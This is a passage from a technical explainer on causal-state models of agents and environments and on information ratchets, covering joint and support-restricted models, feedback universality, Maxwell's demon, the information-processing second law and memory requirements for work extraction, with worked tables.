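These conditions exclude several familiar cases. In the hidden-bit environment with noisy readings, the forecasts after long leads come arbitrarily close together, so the smallest difference is zero and the theorem does not apply. The linear theorem still applies, because the linear dimension is 2. The Golden Mean Process never produces two 0s in a row, but a language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Even a network that had learned the process almost perfectly would therefore fail the requirement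 that the network and the process allow the same histories.

### What nobody has built

Neither Rosas and colleagues nor Cifuentes reports an experiment, and their methods have so far been applied only to small examples on paper. One obstacle is size, because the reductions start from a list of all the states of a world model, and a deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. A designer who cannot store the original model would have to build the small model directly or learn it from data, as Boots and colleagues did for a simulated robot in one room.

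The theory of Rosas and colleagues also requires the model to reproduce the interface exactly, and they leave approximate versions to future work. A designer who does not know the real interface has no guarantee that an agent will behave the same outside the simulation as inside.

Cifuentes proved these theorems partly to explain why different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. The theorems apply to networks only if the networks contain transducers of these kinds, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear one in a network. The paper proposes training networks on data from a known linear transducer and then looking for that transducer in their internal states.

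## What changes when the agent is modelled as well as its environment?

The simulated worlds of the previous section have to respond correctly to any agent, so their models leave the agent out. Someone who wants to predict what a particular robot will do in a particular room has to model the robot too. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three things that such a person might want to predict:

- the environment channel, which gives the probabilities of observations given actions;
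- the agent channel, which gives the probabilities of actions given observations;
- the joint process, which consists of the actions and observations together as they occur.

They then define causal states for the environment channel, the agent channel and the joint process, grouping the same histories of actions and observations in three different ways. The environment channel's causal states are those of its epsilon-transducer, and the joint process's are those of an epsilon-machine whose symbols are action-observation pairs. The agent channel takes observations as input and produces actions as output, so two histories are equivalent if Pr(future actions | future observations, history) is the same after both, for every sequence of future observations. The agent's epsilon-transducer describes how the agent would act whatever it observed, including observations that its present environment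 never produces. It does not include the agent's reasons, and inferring goals from it requires further assumptions.

Baltieri and colleagues use the hidden bit to show why the joint model is not simply the other two combined.

### A controller that never holds for long

Suppose the readings of the hidden bit are now wrong one time in five. If an agent re-tosses and reads a 1, then keeps holding and reading 1s, its belief that the bit is 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.94, 0.985, 0.996 and so on without end. As before, each belief is a separate causal state, so the environment's epsilon-transducer has infinitely many states.

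Baltieri and colleagues connect this environment to a controller with three memory states. The controller re-tosses the bit and then holds once. If it reads 0, it re-tosses. If it reads 1, it holds a second time and then re-tosses, whatever the second reading is. The three memory states correspond to being about to re-toss, hold for the first time, or hold for the second time, and they are also the causal states of the agent channel.

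The joint process has five causal states:

| Controller's next action | Readings since the last re-toss | Belief that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-toss | no longer relevant | no longer relevant | 0.5 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so only a few beliefs arise and the joint model is finite. When the controller is about to re-toss, the belief no longer matters because the re-toss will erase the bit's current value.

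None of the three groupings is a finer version of both others, as these pairs of histories show:

| Two histories | Environment channel | Agent channel | Joint process |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Re-toss, read 1" and "re-toss, read 0" | different states | same state | different states |
| "Re-toss, read 0, hold, read 0" and "re-toss, read 1, hold, read 0" | different states | same state | same state |
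| "Re-toss, read 1" and "re-toss, read 0, hold, read 1, hold, read 1" | same state | different states | different states |

In the second pair, the beliefs are 0.06 and 0.5, but the difference would show only if the controller held. In the third pair, the belief is 0.8 after both histories, so the environment would respond the same way to the same further actions, but the controller is about to hold after one history and re-toss after the other.

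The separate models can be combined if we also assume that knowing the causal states of both the environment and the agent is enough to predict the joint future. The joint model then has at most as many states as there are pairs of causal states that actually occur. In this example nine pairs occur, and the joint model merges the five in which the controller is about to re-toss into one state. Baltieri and colleagues point out that the simpler bound, the product of the two models' sizes, is useless here because one of the models is infinite.

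### Leaving out what the agent never does

The environment's epsilon-transducer covers every sequence of actions, including ones this controller will never produce, such as a thousand holds in a row. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a support-restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might take.

An action is supported after a history if the agent takes it there with a probability above zero. For a supported action a and an observation o, the restricted model uses the ordinary conditional probability, computed from the joint process:

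Pr(o | a, history) = Pr(a, o | history) / Pr(a | history).

For an unsupported action the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined. The restricted model then enters a state called the sink and emits a special failure symbol at every step from then on. The restricted agent model works the same way, with a failure symbol for observations that the environment never produces.

The main theorem is that anyone with the joint model can compute the restricted environment model from it. If two histories belong to the same joint causal state, every future string of actions and observations has the same probability after both, so the numerators and denominators in the formula are the same. They therefore support the same next actions and give the same forecasts for the next observation. Because the joint model is unifilar, any supported action and its observation take both histories to the same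 joint state, and the argument repeats for the next step. Each restricted state other than the sink is therefore a group of one or more joint states, and the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model.

The unrestricted model does not guarantee this. The second pair of histories in the last table share a joint state but belong to different states of the environment channel, so the joint state does not determine the environment's state.

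| Model of the hidden bit and its controller | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Environment channel | infinite |
| Agent channel | 3 |
| Joint process | 5 |
| Environment channel, supported actions only | 5 and the sink |
| Agent channel, supported observations only | 3 and the sink |

Restriction does not shrink the agent model here, because the noise makes every reading possible at every step.

Marking unsupported actions with a failure symbol keeps equivalence between histories transitive, though it adds states. If unsupported actions were ignored instead, a history that leads to a re-toss would be equivalent to every history that leads to a first hold, because they have no supported action in common. But the histories that lead to a first hold are not all equivalent to one another, since their forecasts differ (0.68 and 0.32). Li and colleagues met the same problem in imitation, where compatibility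 was not always transitive.

Because of this, restricted models are not always smaller, although Baltieri and colleagues describe them as simpler in general. For example, a channel that copies its input needs only one state, but its restricted model needs three when the input is the Golden Mean Process. One state follows an input of 1, when either input may come next, and another follows an input of 0, when only a 1 may come next. The third is the sink. A restricted environment model includes part of the agent's behaviour, so complicated behaviour can make the model of a simple environment larger.

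### What an agent's own records leave out

With enough data, a learner that saw only records of this controller's runs could find the five joint states and predict future records as well as possible. Its model would still contain nothing about a third hold in a row, just as passive records could not reveal the channel that jams after two 0s.

Further assumptions can fill part of the gap. Suppose the learner also knows that the environment has linear dimension 2. The controller always holds after a re-toss and after a held reading of 1, so the learner can find the PSR weights for "hold, read 1" from the records and use them to forecast any number of holds that all read 1. But the controller never holds after a held reading of 0, so the records do not determine the weights for "hold, read 0", and the learner cannot predict what would follow that reading if the controller held again.

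A more direct remedy is for the controller to press a random button occasionally, so that every action has nonzero probability after every history. The restricted model would then match the full environment model, and the joint model would become infinite too. In the original example, even one random press in a million raises the memory needed for optimal prediction of the joint process from 2.1 bits to about 3, because the belief now matters just before a re-toss, when the controller might hold after all. A learner would need a very long record to detect the difference.

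Baltieri and colleagues conclude that when a neural network learns a compact representation from an agent's runs, the representation may describe the interaction between agent and environment rather than the environment itself. The network can predict those runs perfectly and still fail once the agent's policy changes. Boots and colleagues' robot did not have this problem because its training data came from random actions. Researchers often face it when they train agents on recorded data from older policies or human experts.

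A network that predicts an agent's runs should distinguish the joint causal states of the agent and environment, while one that has to plan for arbitrary actions should distinguish the environment's causal states. Ignoring the belief just before a re-toss would therefore be a fault in a planner but not in a predictor of this controller.

### Any joint process can be split into two agents

The hidden-bit example took the division between agent and environment as given. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer who sees only two streams of symbols may treat them as the result of two agents responding to each other. Its feedback universality theorem shows that this is always possible, because every joint process has a pair of transducers that generate it, each receiving the other's output.

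Call the streams x and y, and suppose that y comes first within each step. The rules of probability allow an observer to split each step in two:

Pr(xₜ, yₜ | past) = Pr(yₜ | past) × Pr(xₜ | yₜ, past).

Multiplying these conditional probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the whole record. The observer then groups the y factors into one product and the x factors into another. The first product contains the probability of each y given earlier events, so it is a candidate for an interface that turns x into y. The second is a candidate for an interface that turns y into x.

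The two products, one for the agent and one for the environment, define interfaces only if neither anticipates its inputs. Summing over all possible later outputs gives the probability of the outputs up to a given time. The probabilities at each later step add up to 1, so those factors disappear, and the later inputs disappear with them. The result depends only on earlier inputs, as the condition requires. Every interface that does not anticipate its inputs has a transducer, since a machine could, if necessary, remember its entire record. Connecting the two transducers in a loop multiplies the products together again and recovers the original process.

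The factorisation comes from James Massey's 1990 work on channels with feedback. Ehrlich and colleagues later observed that a transducer can produce each of the two factors.

The proof depends on an arbitrary choice of which stream comes first. Suppose that two screens always show the same fair coin toss. With y first, the theorem gives one agent that tosses a coin and another that copies it. Putting x first reverses the roles. But a third device might be tossing the coin and driving both screens, so that neither responds to the other. The records would be the same in all three cases. The theorem therefore shows that the system can be described as two agents, but not that it contains them.

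The memory of the parts also cannot be inferred from the memory of the whole. Suppose two agents have no memory. The first repeats whatever symbol it receives, and the second replies to a 1 with a fair coin toss and to a 0 with a 1. The second agent's replies form the Golden Mean Process, which takes 0.918 bits of memory to predict. That memory is in the symbol passed between the agents. Ehrlich and colleagues show that two memoryless agents can generate any process in which the next symbol depends only on the last one. They contrast this with networks without loops, in which the whole cannot be more complex than its parts combined.

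Since a split always exists, Ehrlich and colleagues measure how useful it is by how many numbers an observer needs to track. Suppose that each agent has three memory states and that the symbol in transit can take three values. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so a belief about them takes 26 numbers. But if the observer sees both streams, and its beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, because each agent's memory depends only on its own inputs and outputs. The observer then needs only 2 numbers for the first agent's memory and 8 for the second agent's memory and the symbol in transit, or 10 in total. The transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on such data appear to use this smaller representation.

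This gives a reason to describe a country as many interacting people, if each person is simple compared with the whole. But it does not pick out a unique boundary. The same process may have several economical splits, as the two screens do, and some processes may have none. Ehrlich and colleagues say their framework raises but does not settle the question of where one agent ends and another begins.

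### Is every transducer an agent?

Crutchfield and Jurgens come close to answering yes. They define a cognitive agent as a transducer that maps a stream of observations to "informational variables", running measurements of how surprising, structured or predictable the agent's surroundings are. The observing agent described earlier produces these measurements from the epsilon-machine it carries.

For example, an agent might watch the Golden Mean Process and report its surprise at each symbol, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that symbol. If the last symbol was a 1 and the agent then sees 1, 0, 1, 1, it reports 1, 1, 0, 1. Over the long run, the reports average to the entropy rate.

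Crutchfield and Jurgens call such a series of reports an information process. They prove that if the environment's statistics are constant over time, the reports' statistics are too, under conditions such as the agent observing the environment through a fixed-length window. An engineer could then use the average of a long series to judge how well an agent is working. They also consider agents with the wrong model. If this agent saw two 0s in a row, which its epsilon-machine does not allow, it would return to its starting state and start locating itself again. In the same situation, Baltieri's restricted models enter the sink and never leave it.

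This agent has an agent channel but does not influence its environment. Its reports depend only on its observations, so the joint process has the same two causal states as the Golden Mean Process alone. A rain gauge that displayed how unusual each day's rainfall was would also qualify. Crutchfield and Jurgens accept that their notion of cognition falls short of what animals do. Together, this notion and the universality theorem mean that an observer can describe either stream in any pair as an agent, so being a transducer cannot distinguish agents from other things.

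### The agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object more generally, in the essay *Embedded Agency*, to theories that place an agent outside its environment and connect the two only through fixed inputs and outputs. A real agent is part of the world, made of the same materials and much smaller than the whole. Other parts of the world can damage or change it, and it may have to reason about itself. Baltieri and colleagues name this idea as the inspiration for their joint model.

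The joint model addresses part of the criticism. It takes no outside input and predicts the agent's actions in the same way as the environment's responses. It also captures the effects of the loop between agent and environment, such as the agent's behaviour preventing some beliefs from ever arising.

Modelling the agent as well as its environment still requires a fixed list of actions and a fixed list of observations, and someone must first sort the records into these two lists. Suppose rain sometimes gets into the controller and makes it re-toss forever. The joint process can include this as a small probability, at each step, that the re-tossing never stops. The agent channel would then contain the same small probability, so the breakdown would count as part of the agent's behaviour. Neither model distinguishes a controller that has changed its policy from one that rain has damaged.

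The joint model also describes what an outside observer needs to remember, which may be more than the agent can. The controller has three memory states and the joint model of its own interaction has five, so the controller would need more memory to keep track of that model. If it had more memory and used the forecasts to choose its actions, the joint process would change and the model would be out of date. A self-model used this way has to remain correct after the agent acts on it, and the definitions of Baltieri and colleagues do not cover how an agent could find one.

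To decide whether to hold after a held reading of 0, an agent also needs to know what would happen if it did. The joint model gives that action probability zero, and the restricted environment model returns only the failure symbol. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related problem, in which an agent that can work out what it is going to do has no sound way to reason about the alternatives. The full environment channel does contain the answer, but it treats actions as inputs from outside, which is the assumption Demski and Garrabrant wanted to remove.

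## How does an information ratchet turn patterns into work?

A physical agent must obey the laws of thermodynamics as it senses, remembers and acts. Physicists study what those laws allow using a model called an information ratchet, a transducer that reads and rewrites a tape of symbols while exchanging heat and work. A ratchet can extract work by making an orderly tape more random, and the increase in the tape's entropy rate limits how much work it can extract.

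### Maxwell's demon and Landauer's bound

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later called Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one side becomes hot and the other cold. An engine could run on the difference, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer, from Rolf Landauer, Charles Bennett and Oliver Penrose, is that the demon must record what it observes and eventually erase the record. Under Landauer's bound, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The work needed to erase the record cancels the work gained from sorting the molecules.

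Mandal and Jarzynski (2012), in *Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon*, point out that this answer is widely accepted, though some critics doubt that random data have any thermodynamic significance. They supply a concrete example, which they say the debate had lacked.

### A machine that reads a tape

The device has three positions, A, B and C, and a tape of bits moves past it at a constant speed. Thermal fluctuations make it step at random between A and B and between B and C. It can step from C to A only if the bit in front of it flips from 0 to 1 at the same moment, and from A to C only if the bit flips from 1 to 0. Each step from C to A lifts a weight, and each step from A to C lowers it.

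If the device interacted with only one bit, it would wander back and forth and lift nothing in the long run. But if every incoming bit is a 0, the tape carries away each bit that the device has turned into a 1 and brings a new 0. The device can no longer undo that step, so it keeps turning in one direction and lifting the weight. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, while the tape leaves as a random mixture of 0s and 1s.

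What the device does depends on the weight. Suppose that 90% of the incoming bits are 0s, and that each bit stays long enough to reach equilibrium with the device:

- If each lift takes 0.85 kT, 70% of the outgoing bits are 0s. On average the device makes 0.2 net lifts per bit, so it gains 0.17 kT per bit. Mandal and Jarzynski call this an engine.
- If each lift takes 2.94 kT, 95% of the outgoing bits are 0s. The weight falls on average, which uses up 0.15 kT per bit and makes the tape more orderly. The device is then an eraser.
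- If a light weight hangs on the opposite side, it falls while the tape becomes more random. This uses up both resources for nothing, and the device is a dud.

Mandal and Jarzynski mapped these regimes over every mix of incoming bits and every weight, for a short and a long interaction time. An engine can lift any weight if the tape is all 0s or all 1s, and no weight if the tape is an even random mixture of the two.

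### The ratchet as a transducer

*Identifying Functional Thermodynamics in Autonomous Maxwellian Ratchets* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2015) describes an information ratchet as a transducer. Its inputs are the original symbols on the tape, its outputs are the rewritten symbols, and its memory is the ratchet's state.

Earlier machines produced output whose entropy rate is hard to calculate, because their output models are not unifilar. Boyd and colleagues therefore designed a ratchet with only two states, A and B, and few transitions. Two probabilities, p and q, describe it completely.

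The transitions must satisfy detailed balance, a condition that holds for systems in contact with a heat reservoir at a fixed temperature. If a transition has probability P and its reverse has probability R, the transition releases kT ln(P/R) of energy as heat, or absorbs heat if that number is negative. (The paper prints this relation with the sign reversed, but its energy values follow the correct version.) The probabilities therefore determine the heat that each transition draws from the reservoir. In one of the designs that Boyd and colleagues describe, the ratchet turns all of this heat into work by lifting weights:

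| Transition (state, symbol) | Probability | Work gained, in units of kT |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0 → B, 0 | 1 | ln(1 − p) |
| B, 0 → A, 0 | 1 − p | −ln(1 − p) |
| B, 0 → A, 1 | p | ln(q/p) |
| A, 1 → B, 0 | q | −ln(q/p) |
| A, 1 → B, 1 | 1 − q | −ln(1 − q) |
| B, 1 → A, 1 | 1 | ln(1 − q) |

Negative entries mean that a weight falls. The ratchet alternates between states A and B regardless of the symbols on the tape, so its memory works as a clock and records nothing about them. In state B the ratchet sometimes turns a 0 into a 1, and in state A it sometimes turns a 1 into a 0.

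In one example, the symbols on the tape are independent, 90% of them are 0s, p = 0.15 and q = 0.4. Turning a 0 into a 1 gains kT ln(0.4/0.15) = 0.98 kT, and this happens in 6.75% of steps. The reverse change loses the same amount in 2% of steps. Multiplying each energy change in the table by its frequency and adding the results gives a net gain of 0.025 kT per symbol, which is close to the most this ratchet can extract from this tape.

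The paper's main design has only one weight, which rises when the ratchet turns a 0 into a 1. Attaching the ratchet to a new symbol takes no work on average, the weight gains 0.055 kT, and detaching the ratchet from the old symbol takes 0.029 kT. The net work is the same as before.

### The information-processing second law

Boyd and colleagues prove that the average work W per symbol obeys

W ≤ kT ln 2 × (h′ − h),

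where h is the entropy rate of the input tape and h′ that of the output tape, both in bits per symbol. This result is the information-processing second law. It holds for any ratchet with a finite number of states, each with finite energy.

The proof starts from the ordinary second law, under which the combined entropy of the ratchet, the tape and the heat reservoir cannot fall. Drawing heat from the reservoir lowers its entropy, so the entropy of the ratchet and tape must rise by at least as much. A ratchet with a finite number of states can store only a limited amount of entropy, so its share per symbol shrinks to zero over a long run, and the tape must supply the rest. Over N steps, the entropy of the N symbols processed changes from about Nh to about Nh′. Dividing by N gives the law.

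Suppose that 90% of the symbols on a binary tape are 1s and that each symbol is independent of the others. The entropy rate is then 0.469 bits, the same as for the agent that always held the hidden bit.

The output of a binary tape cannot have an entropy rate above 1 bit, so the gain is at most 0.531 bits. At 300 K the work per symbol is therefore at most 0.531 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.37 kT.

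A tape with 90% 0s has the same limit, and neither machine comes close to it. The Mandal–Jarzynski device can extract about 0.17 kT. The two-state ratchet, with the values above, extracts 0.025 kT. It raises the entropy rate by only 0.088 bits, and for that rise the law limits the work to 0.061 kT.

Mandal and Jarzynski had already suggested a law of this form in their supplementary material, without deriving it, and Boyd and colleagues credit them. Soon after the ratchet paper appeared, a critic claimed priority for the law. Boyd and colleagues replied in *Memoryless Thermodynamics?* (2015) that the critic had misapplied results for channels without memory.

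### Why single-symbol entropy is not enough

Mandal and Jarzynski's main bound compares the entropies of single symbols, which depend only on how common each symbol is. The bound holds for their device because its incoming bits are independent, but it can fail when the tape has a pattern and the ratchet has memory.

On the tape 0101…, half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so the single-symbol entropy is already at its maximum of 1 bit, and a bound based on it would allow no work. But the entropy rate is zero, because each symbol determines the next. A ratchet that remembers the last symbol can therefore extract up to kT ln 2 of work per symbol by letting each one become random. A ratchet without memory gains nothing, because it cannot distinguish the tape from a series of fair coin flips. In *Correlation-powered Information Engines and the Thermodynamics of Self-Correction*, Boyd, Mandal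 and Crutchfield (2016) designed an engine that runs only on correlations of this kind. *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (2016) examines what range of past contexts an engine has to recognise to benefit from them.

When the incoming symbols are independent, the single-symbol bound is valid but can be misleading, because a ratchet may add a pattern to the tape. The four cases below are for the two-state ratchet and a tape with 90% 0s:

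| p | q | Work (kT per symbol) | Change in entropy rate (bits) | Change in single-symbol entropy (bits) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | +0.025 | +0.09 | +0.13 | Engine |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.17 | +0.41 | Dud |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.08 | Eraser |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −1.56 | −0.19 | +0.53 | Eraser |

In the last row, the ratchet almost always writes a 0 in state A and a 1 in state B. The output nearly alternates, so it is easier to predict than the input, even though 0s and 1s are now equally common. This ratchet would look ineffective if judged by single-symbol entropy.

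Boyd and colleagues varied p and q from 0 to 1 on a tape with 90% 0s and found all three regimes. They say other mixes of symbols behave similarly. They also discovered erasure by adding order, but they placed it at low p and thought high-p erasers make individual symbols more predictable. Their printed formula for single-symbol entropy mistakenly adds the probability of a 0 in state B to the probability of a 1 in state A. With the correct sum, single-symbol entropy rises whenever p is more than a ninth of q. Every eraser with p above 1/9 therefore works by adding order, and the erasers that make individual symbols more predictable have very low p.

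Most ratchets produce output that is harder to analyse. In *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) extended the method to ratchets with any finite number of states and transitions. They also studied how ratchets build up and break down patterns, as well as changing the tape's randomness.

### Learning as work production

The ratchets so far had fixed settings. One could instead try many ratchets on copies of the same tape and keep the one that produces the most work. In *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) show that this selects the model under which the data are most probable, as maximum-likelihood estimation does in machine learning.

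This result covers only efficient agents, meaning ratchets that waste no energy on a tape with the statistics they were built for. Such an agent contains a model of the tape, and its memory must hold at least the causal states of that model's epsilon-machine.

If the tape has n possible symbols and the model gives the next symbol probability r, the agent gains kT ln(nr) when that symbol arrives. It gains work when the model did better than a uniform guess and loses work when the model did worse. Adding up the gains over a tape of L symbols gives

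W = kT × [ln Pr(tape | model) + L ln n].

Only the first term depends on the model. For example, suppose that the training tape has ten binary symbols, nine of them 1s, and the candidate models treat the symbols as independent:

| Model's probability of a 1 | Work from the tape (kT) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.68 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | −13.9 |

The model that matches the observed frequency is best. Its 3.68 kT is ten times the entropy-rate limit of 0.37 kT per symbol.

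Boyd and colleagues give an example with memoryless agents, which can learn how common each symbol is but not the order in which symbols come. They leave learning with memory to later research, along with the question of whether the winning agent keeps producing work from new symbols. It may not if, for example, its training tape has five symbols and all are 1s. The winner is then a model that gives 1s probability 1, and it gains 3.47 kT, but a single 0 afterward would make it lose an infinite amount of work. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) treats such unbounded waste as the physical form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to perform well on new data. The paper proposes adding a penalty during training that is proportional to the work a model wastes.

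An engine can also do well without any training. Merhav (2026), in *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite–State Information Engines*, designs engines whose energy levels are fixed before anyone sees the tape. Choosing the energy levels amounts to choosing a data-compression code, and the work extracted is kT times the amount by which the code shortens the tape, measured in nats. A code that compresses many kinds of data well therefore gives an engine that extracts work well from many kinds of tape.

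In one of Merhav's designs, the energy of a segment depends only on how many 1s it contains, so the engine can gain work whichever symbol is more common. From a ten-symbol segment with nine 1s it gets at most 2.2 kT, compared with 3.68 kT for an engine built for that mix. For a hundred symbols with ninety 1s, the figures are 34.2 and 36.8 kT, so the penalty for not knowing the mix in advance is smaller relative to the total. If a ten-symbol segment has five 1s, the engine loses about 1 kT. Approaching these figures takes a long series of ratchets that each waste very little and pass their output tape to the next. Merhav proves that, over long tapes, no engine with a finite number of internal states can beat the limit that such designs approach, even if its designer knows the tape.

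### In what sense is a ratchet an agent?

A ratchet receives symbols, keeps a memory and emits symbols, so it has an agent channel in the sense of the previous section. *A Demon that remembers* (2026), which extends ratchets to quantum systems, presents the ratchet as a model of an autonomous agent with a predetermined policy. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu also call their ratchets agents, but they concede that "any physical system can be thought of as an agent".

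The tape is a much simpler environment than those in reinforcement learning. A ratchet changes each symbol only as the symbol leaves, so its actions don't affect what arrives next. An ordinary epsilon-machine is therefore enough to describe the incoming tape, and the ratchet never has to give up work now to learn something useful later, as the agent in the Tiger problem gives up reward to listen.

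This is also why learning and work production coincide. For an efficient ratchet, any model that gives the tape a higher probability also yields more work. The Tiger listener, by contrast, gets no extra reward for distinguishing a lead of ten from a lead of eleven. The equivalence therefore depends on a task where acting well requires only predicting well, so it does not show that agents in general learn best by maximising a reward.

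*A neural-network Maxwell's demon learns cold damping for work extraction* (2026) studies feedback without a tape. It trains a neural network to extract as much power as possible from a simulated cantilever, a tiny beam that thermal noise keeps vibrating. The network periodically moves a trap that pulls on the beam, so each action affects the motion it will observe later. When the network received the positions of the beam and trap, it learned a better version of a hand-designed strategy. When it received the beam's velocity, it learned to shift the trap roughly in proportion to that velocity, which acts like extra friction. This strategy came close to the theoretical limit on power.

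In all these studies, the researchers chose the goal. The two-state ratchet with p = 0.95 and q = 0.5 fails as an engine but works as an eraser, though its transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Mandal and Jarzynski offer an account of their device in which the bits' tendency to become random drives the engine, and the demon only makes this possible.

Boyd and colleagues wonder whether physical systems might tend towards higher work production without anyone selecting them, and cite earlier research suggesting that they might. One of the cited studies also found that a machine-learning method did markedly better than such a system.

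## How much memory must an agent have to exploit its environment?

In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a regulator needs to keep a system steady. His result is called the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a gust of wind turns a dial with ten positions by anything from 0 to 9 places, and a regulator then tries to turn it back to 0. If the regulator sees how far the wind turned the dial and can turn it by any number of places, it always succeeds. If it can turn the dial only by 0 or 5 places, each final position can come from at most two gusts, one for each turn, so the ten possible gusts must lead to at least five final positions.

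Ashby measured variety as log₂ of the number of distinguishable possibilities, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) explains. His law is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses,

provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. For the dial, the minimum is log₂ 10 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

Poor sensing limits a regulator just as having too few responses does. If a regulator could make all ten turns but saw only whether the wind had moved the dial by an odd or an even number of places, it would use at most two of them. Ashby concluded that a system's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

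The dial's regulator acts while it can still observe what the wind did, but an agent that responds to something it can no longer observe has to remember it. In *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield ask how much of the past an information ratchet must track to extract the most work from its tape.

### Tapes without a pattern

Consider a ratchet with a single state, and therefore no memory. It turns a 0 into a 1 with probability u, and a 1 into a 0 with probability d. If a fraction f of the incoming symbols are 0s, the average work per symbol is

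W = kT × [f u − (1 − f) d] × ln(d/u).

The bracket is the net share of symbols that change from 0 to 1, and kT ln(d/u) is the work from each change.

When every symbol is a 0, the best settings are d = 1 and u = 1/e ≈ 0.37, and the ratchet gains kT/e ≈ 0.37 kT per symbol. Settings that gain more from each change make the change less often, which lowers the average gain. The information-processing second law allows up to kT ln 2 ≈ 0.69 kT per symbol. On the tape with 90% 0s from the previous section, the best single-state ratchet gains 0.24 kT per symbol, compared with 0.17 kT for Mandal and Jarzynski's device and a second-law limit of 0.37 kT.

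Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield prove that when the input symbols are binary and independent, no ratchet with a finite number of states can extract more work than the best single-state ratchet. Memory doesn't help because past symbols contain no information about the next one. It can even reduce the work extracted, because a ratchet with several states may leave a pattern on the outgoing tape that it could have turned into work.

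The proof fails for ratchets with infinitely many states. The paper describes one that gains 2kT/e ≈ 0.74 kT per symbol from a tape of 1s, which is more than kT ln 2. Its state spreads over more and more possibilities without reaching a steady distribution, and the growing disorder in its memory accounts for the extra energy.

### An engine for the alternating tape

On the tape 0101…, half the symbols are 0s, so f = 1/2 and the formula becomes

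W = ½ kT × (u − d) × ln(d/u).

If u is larger than d, the logarithm is negative, and if u is smaller, the bracket is negative. A single-state ratchet therefore can't gain anything, and it avoids a loss only when u = d. The same is true on the tape 00110011… and any other tape with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

A ratchet that remembers its place in the pattern may, as the previous section explained, gain up to kT ln 2 per symbol.

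Boyd and colleagues designed a ratchet for this tape. Its two main states, A and B, alternate as the tape moves. The combinations "A with a 0" and "B with a 1" have kT more energy than "A with a 1" and "B with a 0". In each step, heat first changes the ratchet's state and perhaps the symbol. Then the next symbol arrives, which may raise or lower the energy. Any energy this releases becomes work.

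| State and incoming symbol | What the ratchet does | Probability | Work when the next symbol arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | Keeps the 1 and moves to B | 1/e | +kT |
| A, 1 | Writes a 0 and moves to B | 1 − 1/e | 0 |
| B, 0 | Keeps the 0 and moves to A | 1/e | +kT |
| B, 0 | Writes a 1 and moves to A | 1 − 1/e | 0 |
| A, 0 | Keeps the 0 and moves to B | 1 | −kT |
| B, 1 | Keeps the 1 and moves to A | 1 | −kT |

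In the top row, for example, the ratchet absorbs kT of heat to reach "B with a 1". The next symbol is a 0, so the combination becomes "B with a 0" and releases kT as work.

If the ratchet is in A whenever a 1 arrives, it is synchronized with the tape and uses only the first four rows. It gains kT/e per symbol on average, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, which is roughly half the upper limit. The outgoing tape has an entropy rate of 0.95 bits per symbol, so the ratchet uses up nearly all the tape's order but converts only part of it into work.

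### Losing step and recovering it

If the ratchet is in A when a 0 arrives, it is out of step and uses only the last two rows. At every symbol it draws kT from the weight, releases it as heat and leaves the tape unchanged. This loss is about 2.7 times the gain from being in step. With only states A and B, the ratchet would be equally likely to start in or out of step and would stay that way, so it would lose 0.32 kT per symbol on average.

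Boyd and colleagues therefore added a third state, C. At each symbol, an out-of-step ratchet has a probability δ of moving to C instead of continuing its cycle. It moves from C to A after meeting a 0, or to B after meeting a 1. Because the tape alternates, the next symbol is a 1 if the ratchet moved to A and a 0 if it moved to B, which puts it back in step. On a perfect tape it then stays in step, because it can enter C only when it meets a 0 in A or a 1 in B.

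Recovery has a price even when the ratchet never needs it. The transition probabilities must satisfy detailed balance, so a larger δ reduces the gain from being in step to (1 − δ)kT/e. This matters when the tape contains errors, which Boyd and colleagues model as a probability that a symbol repeats instead of alternating. Each repeat knocks an in-step ratchet out of step. The designer has to choose a δ large enough for quick recovery but small enough to leave a useful gain. If the ratchet always leaves C after one symbol, their formula gives these best results:

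| Probability of a repeat | Best δ | Work (kT per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Once the probability of a repeat exceeds 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, no choice of δ yields any work. The tape's entropy rate at that point is still only 0.84 bits per symbol, so a better design might gain up to 0.11 kT per symbol. This ratchet fails because it loses much more when out of step than it gains when in step.

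### Memory that matches the tape

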